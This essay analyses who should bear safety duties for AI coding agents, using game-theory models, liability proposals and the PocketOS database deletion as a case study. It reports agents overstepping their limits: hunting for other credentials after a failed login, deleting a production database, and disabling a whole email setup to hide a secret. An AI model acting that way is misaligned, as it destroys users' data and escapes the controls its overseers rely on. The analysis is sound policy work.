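The toolmakers could pay the model developer to fix the model, leaving both sides better off. Adding a model fix to the harness fixes would cost the developer an extra $120,000 and save the toolmakers a total of $360,000. But once the model was fixed, each toolmaker could save another $44,000 by quietly removing its check. The developer would agree only if it could prevent this, for example with an enforceable contract.

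### What happens when only one side has a legal duty?

Computer scientists Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari built two models of companies in this position. The first, in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), covers performance but not safety. A "generalist" makes a general-purpose technology, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to divide the revenue, which increases with the technology's performance. The generalist then pays to raise performance to some level, and the specialist decides whether to pay to raise it further.

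Even a company that could dictate the terms may prefer to give up part of the revenue, because a larger share gives the other company a reason to improve the product. When there are many specialists, some improve the technology (contributors), some sell it unchanged (free-riders) and some stay out of the market (abstainers). In Laufer and colleagues' terms, a toolmaker that relied entirely on the model's training for safety would be a free-rider.

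The second model, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, adds safety and a regulator. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The companies divide the revenue, then the generalist raises safety from zero to a level g, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. Either can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, if the generalist's share of revenue is d, the profits are:

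Generalist: d × s − g²

Specialist: (1 − d) × s − (s − g)²

The squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

If the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety, since the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist then raises safety from zero to 0.49, which is lower than the 0.5 reached without the rule. The specialist barely makes a profit, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245.

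Under the same equal split, a requirement of 0.38 would lower safety further, to 0.38. Below 0.375, the generalist would do better by investing as before, and safety would return to 0.5. So a weak requirement does harm only within a certain range. Laufer and colleagues prove that with these kinds of costs, some harmful requirement exists for every fixed split that gives both companies a share. In their own worked example, the companies renegotiate after the regulator's announcement. The generalist ends up with 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49.

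Rules for both companies can instead raise safety and leave both better off. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles to 1, and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. A promise alone would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the generalist had invested. The rules assure each company that the other will do its part, an assurance that the toolmakers' deal with the developer lacked.

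A weak rule can also increase the risk in the ten-tool example. Suppose the toolmakers have only $500,000 each and will not add checks voluntarily. The developer still loses $1 million per incident, so it fixes the model, and the yearly chance of a loss in each tool is 4%. A new law then requires every toolmaker to install a basic check that cuts the chance by 55%. The model fix would then save the developer only $270,000 in lost business, so the developer stops paying for the fix and the chance rises to 4.5%.

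A stronger check that cuts the chance by 70% would lower it to 3% even if the model developer stopped paying. In this example, the law backfires only if the required check cuts the chance by between 50% and 60%. This possibility is a good reason to consider how the model developer will respond, but a poor argument against requiring toolmakers to install checks at all.

### How well do the assumptions fit coding tools?

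The order of events in these models is realistic. A model developer trains its model before a toolmaker adapts to it, and can expect the toolmaker to add some protection. However, the developer releases new versions every few months. If it neglected safety in one version, it might lose toolmakers before the next, so it has more reason to invest in safety than it would in a one-round model.

The assumption about revenue is weaker. Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more, so both companies profit from every improvement. Customers can rarely tell whether a tool destroys data once in 100,000 sessions or once in 200,000, and are unlikely to pay more for the safer one. The companies would then invest less in safety than Laufer and colleagues predict. Toolmakers also usually pay model developers by usage, which only roughly resembles sharing revenue.

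In the theoretical models, a specialist can only add safety. In practice, a harness can make an AI model more dangerous, for example through instructions that encourage it to work around errors, as OpenAI found with its own agents. Good training may then reduce risk by less than the model developer's tests suggest.

The second model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish anyone who falls short. A small toolmaker has too few sessions to prove that its failure rate is below one in 100,000, so the regulator could not easily enforce that limit. The regulator could more easily verify that a harness asks for approval before deleting a production database, but this would not guarantee that the approval step prevented a certain share of losses.

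Several important parties are missing from this analysis. The generalist has no rivals, so a toolmaker cannot switch models, and it has no tool of its own that might gain customers when another tool fails. There is also no infrastructure provider to delay a deletion and no customer to keep a backup. In the ten-tool example, if a provider's delay let customers recover from 90% of deletions, the yearly loss would fall from $10 million to $1 million. The harness fixes would then cost $1 million and prevent only $700,000 of losses, so they would no longer be worth buying. The model fix would still prevent $600,000 of losses for $300,000.

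Laufer and colleagues show that a one-sided rule can backfire, but not how often this happens. No one has measured whether model developers reduce their safety work when toolmakers add checks. The companies' decisions also depend on things the theoretical models leave out, such as fear of new laws and employees' concern about safety.

### When many tools fail together

These models treat safety as a fixed level, with no chance events, so they cannot show what happens when many tools fail at once. The ten tools share an AI model, and a faulty update to it could affect all of them in the same week.

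Without fixes, the average loss is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are connected, but the losses are spread differently across years. If the failures are independent, about 65% of years have at least one loss, and the chance that all ten tools fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If the tools always fail together, 90% of years have no loss and 10% have a loss of $100 million.

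A company that can pay for occasional failures may be unable to pay when many happen at once. Suppose the model developer is liable for every loss and has $30 million. If failures are independent, it can pay in full in about 99% of years. If all the tools fail together, it can cover only 30% of the losses. An insurer that covers all ten tools faces the same risk, so it would need much larger reserves and would probably charge more.

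Simultaneous failures could also change the effect of reputation. If the public treated the failure of all ten tools as a single scandal, the model fix would prevent 0.06 scandals a year instead of 0.6 separate incidents, and a scandal would have to cost the model developer more than $5 million to justify the fix. It might easily cost that much, since ten failures in a week would attract far more attention than one, and the developer would struggle to blame ten different harnesses.

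The model fix lowers the yearly chance of a fault shared by all ten tools from 10% to 4%, but such a fault still costs $100 million. The harness fixes leave that chance at 10%, but if they work independently, a shared fault causes only three tools to fail and a loss of $30 million, on average. This advantage would shrink if all ten toolmakers bought the same monitor or copied the same published design, because their checks would tend to miss the same commands.

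The model fix and the harness fixes may also miss the same failures. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people were only about 38% as likely as usual to block a dangerous command that the classifier had missed. If the model fix were likewise only 38% as effective on failures the harness fixes miss, it would stop about 23% of them instead of 60%. The yearly total with both fixes would then be about $3.6 million, still below the $4 million for the harness fixes alone. The model fix is worth its cost if it stops more than 10% of the failures the harness fixes miss.

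## What divisions of duty have been proposed, and how do they hold up?

In the ten-tool example, total costs were lowest when the model developer and the toolmakers both paid for fixes. That result does not show what a law, contract or industry standard should require of each company. Some people would put most duties on the model developer, some would put them on whoever deploys the agent, and some would divide them by layer, so that each company answers for the part it controls. Any such plan has to specify who tests an agent, monitors it in use, reports a failure and repairs the cause.

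### Most duties on the model developer

In late 2023, while the EU was finishing its AI Act, small European software firms argued for placing compliance duties on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Germany, France and Italy had proposed that these developers regulate themselves through pledges and codes of conduct. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* warned that the dominant developers "would otherwise shift the responsibility for compliance to downstream users". The Alliance wanted an outside body to assess the largest models. It told the press that this would deal with compliance "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from", according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023).

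In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the Alliance argued that making a model comply before its developer sells it costs less than leaving each company that builds on it to do the work afterwards, because hundreds of small companies may build on a handful of models. It also argued that a small company could not do some of the work at all, since it cannot see the training data or vouch for how the developer managed risks.

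The Alliance's members stood to save money, and they wanted model developers' duties to apply only above thresholds for computing power, end users and business users. Its president, Oliver Grün, said the law should otherwise regulate only applications. A small developer's model could therefore be exempt even though it can also delete a database. The Alliance's statements also deal with compliance before sale, and include no duty for anyone to monitor live sessions or report accidents.

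Some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion from the economics of accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research by Buiten and colleagues and by Price and Cohen, who found that AI developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders. The company operating a system can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does. This applies to a coding agent that works for hours without supervision. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends a simple policy: "Make AI companies pay for the harm they cause." It objects that under current law a developer is liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury.

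Most of this scholarship is about injuries or catastrophes. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make both manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for foundation models, also with physical injury in mind. The point about who can prevent harm cheaply also applies to a deleted database, but the case for compensation is weaker there because a business can restore its data from a backup, while an injured person has no equivalent.

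The main difficulty is that a model developer cannot foresee every harness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks arise only once a company gives the model particular tools and permissions, so nobody can fully manage them before the model is on sale. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts tort liability for the deployment of AI but considers it ill-suited to the development of frontier models, warning that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards.

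Supporters can reply that some dangerous tendencies appear in many harnesses. Anthropic would not need to know anything about Railway or PocketOS to test whether Claude looks for other credentials after a failed login. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix in the model than in every product built on it. This reply justifies requiring model developers to test for known tendencies, disclose them and correct them, but it does not justify making Anthropic responsible for knowing which of a customer's volumes is live. Nor does it justify excusing toolmakers, who might drop their own checks if they had no duties.

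### Most duties on whoever deploys the agent

"Deployer" has two meanings in this debate. In the AI Act, it means the organisation that uses an AI system, which would be PocketOS. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a company that adapts a model for a particular purpose, which would be Anysphere. A rule that holds "the deployer" responsible could protect a small customer or leave it with all the duties, depending on which meaning it uses.

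Larger business groups favoured this approach during the AI Act negotiations. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by 33 digital trade associations, asked for a law focused on "high-risk uses, not specific technologies". The signatories supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, and wanted companies to allocate responsibilities among themselves. They cited a European Commission estimate that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act for a single product. The SME Alliance had used the same worry about small firms' costs to argue for more regulation of large model developers.

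A Cato Institute article makes an economic case for the same side, using securities law as its example. It argues that if a stockbroker uses a general-purpose model and breaks the rules, the broker is far more likely than the model's supplier to be the party that could have avoided the violation at the lowest cost. This is plausible for a regulated broker, which already has to know the rules of its trade, but less so for a small maker of car rental software, which has no special knowledge of how language models fail.

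In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) uses Promise Theory to assign responsibility. The theory models cooperation between independent agents, which can be people, companies or programs. Each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and whoever receives an offer decides whether to accept it. Burgess concludes that the party that accepts an offer is responsible for that choice, which he calls the "downstream principle", and that blaming the supplier is "bound to end in frustration and conflict".

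Burgess applies the principle to each step of an agent's work. The language model is responsible for accepting a prompt and answering it. The answer is only text, which the harness "doesn't have to" act on, so the company that built the harness is responsible when it does. The service that receives the harness's request is responsible for allowing access, and the customer is ultimately responsible for using the whole chain.

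The principle places more responsibility on suppliers than it first appears to. Burgess holds the suppliers of the software around the model ultimately responsible for shielding the user from harm and for repairing any damage to outsiders. In the PocketOS case, Anysphere would have had to protect PocketOS and help the rental firms, and Railway would have had to answer for accepting the deletion. But Burgess also thinks that terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the customer, except for serious bugs. Since the standard terms for coding tools already do this, a toolmaker could accept his principle without changing its practices.

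Some of the programmers who criticised Crane took the simpler view that PocketOS owned its systems and so had to protect them. PocketOS had chosen the agent, the host and where to keep the token. A tired employee could also have deleted the database, so the company needed a separate backup no matter who supplied its tools.

This argument is sound for backups, which a customer can arrange without understanding the model. It is weaker for the agent's behaviour, because a company can refuse a dangerous command only if it recognises the danger. Reed and colleagues point out that a business using an AI system does not know what assumptions its suppliers made, what risks they found or how their safeguards work. The business could ask for these details in a contract, but suppliers keep many of them confidential, and a customer may not know what to ask for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic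 AI* (2026) adds that the person who approves an agent's last step can be liable for an error while the designer of the faulty component that caused it is not.

Defenders of downstream duties can answer that a company with a legal duty will put pressure on its suppliers. British banking offers some evidence for this. When a firm outsources its computing, the Financial Conduct Authority requires the firm to make sure that the supplier reports developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator and allows inspections. Reed and colleagues say that these rules led suppliers to offer financial firms special contract terms. Burgess mentions that a dissatisfied company can also put pressure on a supplier by switching to another.

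Banks could get those terms because many large customers needed the same thing at the same time. PocketOS had no regulator behind it and little bargaining power. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that voluntary government guidance could help smaller companies press model developers for information about risks, and could influence what courts regard as reasonable care. Reed and colleagues also favour such guidance, though they concede it would not oblige suppliers to answer. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such companies, funded their research.

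If only downstream parties had duties, the toolmaker or the customer would test the agent, monitor it and report failures. But only the model developer could repair a closed model, and Burgess's account includes nothing that would require the developer to do so. A law that regulates only high-risk uses would do even less about coding agents, because most coding tools fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class.

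### Duties divided by layer

Cloud computing has long divided security duties by layer, under the name "shared responsibility". The provider secures its buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Amazon Web Services summarises this as security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. When a customer rents a more complete service, such as a managed database instead of a bare server, the provider takes on more of the work.

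For a coding agent, under this model, Anthropic would test, monitor and repair Claude, Anysphere would do the same for the harness, and Railway would do so for its API. PocketOS would look after its tokens and backups, and each company would report faults in its own layer. Contracts normally put this division into effect, so its strength depends on the remedies they provide, which are small under the terms described earlier.

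The comparison is also technically weak because a model's behaviour depends partly on its harness, while a storage disk does much the same thing whichever program writes to it. A disk's maker can therefore test it separately, but neither the model developer nor the toolmaker can fully test its own part without the other's.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a more specific division for agents that act on a person's online accounts. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for failing to keep logs. The platform would be responsible for negligent security in its interface, and the account holder for knowingly overriding warnings. This fits the PocketOS case fairly well, since the agent went beyond its task and Railway's interface let one request destroy everything. But the proposal doesn't settle whether the application developer or the model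 developer is responsible, because "the agent's provider" could mean Anysphere, Anthropic or both.

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI listed seven practices for running agents safely, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The practices include limiting what an agent can do, asking a person to approve high-stakes decisions, logging the agent's actions and reasoning, monitoring it with other AI systems, making it possible to stop it partway through a task, and giving it an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person.

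In a third-party tool, the toolmaker would handle most of these practices, because the harness controls permissions, approvals and logs. Either company could do the monitoring, as OpenAI's later monitoring of Astra shows. With an identifier, Railway could have known that an agent had sent the deletion request, and might then have held it for confirmation. The practices were recommendations, so a toolmaker that skipped them did not break any rule.

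Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes it as the first national framework designed specifically for agents. It gives guidance on limiting risks, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls and making end users responsible for their part. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

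That gives the organisation running the agent a reason to test it, monitor it and fix what it can. In a case like PocketOS, that organisation could be the customer, which would then carry much the same burden as under a downstream rule. Voluntary guidance also cannot make a model developer report a known weakness to the people who use its model.

Treude proposes dividing responsibility by stages of the work instead of by company. A record would show who was responsible for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying out the change, and merging or deploying the result. Tools would also log the prompts, the agent's actions and the model version. People would then know who was responsible for each stage before anything went wrong.

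At PocketOS, a harness built on Treude's plan would have needed someone to approve the production deletion before running it. The company had started a routine task in staging, which did not amount to approving that deletion. The plan covers testing and repair in less detail, and it still depends on people reading what they approve. Treude presents it as a direction for research, so nothing enforces it yet.

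### Do divided duties let everyone disclaim them?

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus found that this habit also shaped what the engineers thought they were responsible for. Most could see that AI might do harm, but thought that preventing it was someone else's job.

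Engineers at different points in the chain gave different reasons. One who worked on general tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, whose customers might turn the pipes into gun barrels. Another had built a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for them because others had made them, and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". At a third company, the researcher who talked to customers had the relevant knowledge but did not fill in the ethics assessment, because that was the software engineers' job.

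These interviews predate today's coding agents, and most of the harms discussed were biased results or military uses, not deleted files. They also record what people said about their work, so they can't show whether companies with clearer duties had fewer accidents. But more recent interviews suggest a similar conclusion. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a machine-learning engineer described an excuse available to AI developers: "I am just using someone else's component." *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and attributes it to both poor record-keeping and the number of companies involved.

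In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had e-mail accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single e-mail, so it disabled its whole e-mail set-up, without properly checking whether the secret was gone. The study describes this action in one place as disabling the e-mail client and in another as deleting the owner's mail server.

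Shapira and colleagues then ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the framework that allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, and say that the answer could differ between psychology, philosophy and law.

This case is weaker evidence against dividing duties than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately given the agents broad powers and nobody had agreed who would restrict commands or verify requests. It shows how hard it is to assign responsibility after an accident when nobody did so beforehand. If the framework's developer had promised to block destructive commands from strangers, the failure to do so would have been easy to identify.

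Naming each company's duties still leaves gaps between layers. Reed and colleagues note that a failure can result from several choices that were each reasonable on their own. A broad token may be convenient, instant deletion may be what most customers expect, and an agent that works around errors may usually save time. If each company has a duty only to make its own part reasonable, nobody has a duty to check how the parts work together.

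### Reports between the companies

Incident reports could close part of that gap. After the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere could have sent Anthropic the model version, the harness's instructions, the agent's actions and where it found the token. Anthropic could then have searched for the same sequence of actions in other tools to judge whether the model or Cursor's harness was more likely at fault.

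The model developer could detect a recurring problem without a report of every failure. In the earlier example, its model failed about 200 times a month across all tools. If toolmakers noticed and reported one failure in twenty, the developer would receive about ten reports a month, though these would not be enough to measure how often the problem occurs.

Model developers should also warn application developers. Anthropic had described its agents' searches for credentials in a system card, but a direct warning to application developers, with a test they could run in their own harnesses, would have been easier to act on. To send such warnings, a model developer has to know who uses its model. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that he preferred users to register before downloading his company's software, because the company could then contact them.

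Researchers are still working out what an incident report should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, suggests recording the agent's memory, its tool use, and how much autonomy it had and could have had. It concerns security incidents, but the same details would help explain an accidental deletion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a reporting template as a starting point, because existing frameworks differ in how they define and report incidents.

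Companies also have reasons not to report. A session record may contain a customer's code and passwords, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. Anysphere would have to give evidence of its own mistakes to a supplier that sells a competing tool. Anthropic might not want the reports either. Reed and colleagues observe that monitoring creates proof that a company knew about a problem, so a claimant no longer has to argue that it should have known, which could strengthen a negligence claim.

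Voluntary reporting will therefore probably miss the most embarrassing cases. Courts could change this by holding missing records against the company that should have kept them. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Regulators could also require reports, as they do in some parts of finance. Since 2025, the UK Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in incident exercises. The loss of a car rental database would never meet that test, so small customers would need a rule with a much lower threshold.

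### The proposals applied to PocketOS

| Proposal | Who would have had the main duty | What they would have had to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer first | Anthropic | Train and test Claude to stop when a login fails | Railway's instant deletion |
| Burgess's downstream principle | Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS | Refuse or question the deletion at each step | Any duty on Anthropic to share what it knew |
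| Crane's critics | PocketOS | Move the token and keep a separate backup | The behaviour of the agent |
| Cloud-style layers | All four, each for its own part | Secure the model, harness, API, tokens and backups | The way the parts combine |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation running the agent | Limit the agent's access and name someone accountable | A binding duty on suppliers |
| Treude's stages | Whoever starts, approves or carries out each action | Get and record approval for the deletion | Testing and repair of the model |

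Placing a duty on only Anthropic or only PocketOS would not have produced Railway's 48-hour delay. Burgess's principle and the cloud model both cover Railway, but only if they require a company to limit the damage from a request that carries a valid token.
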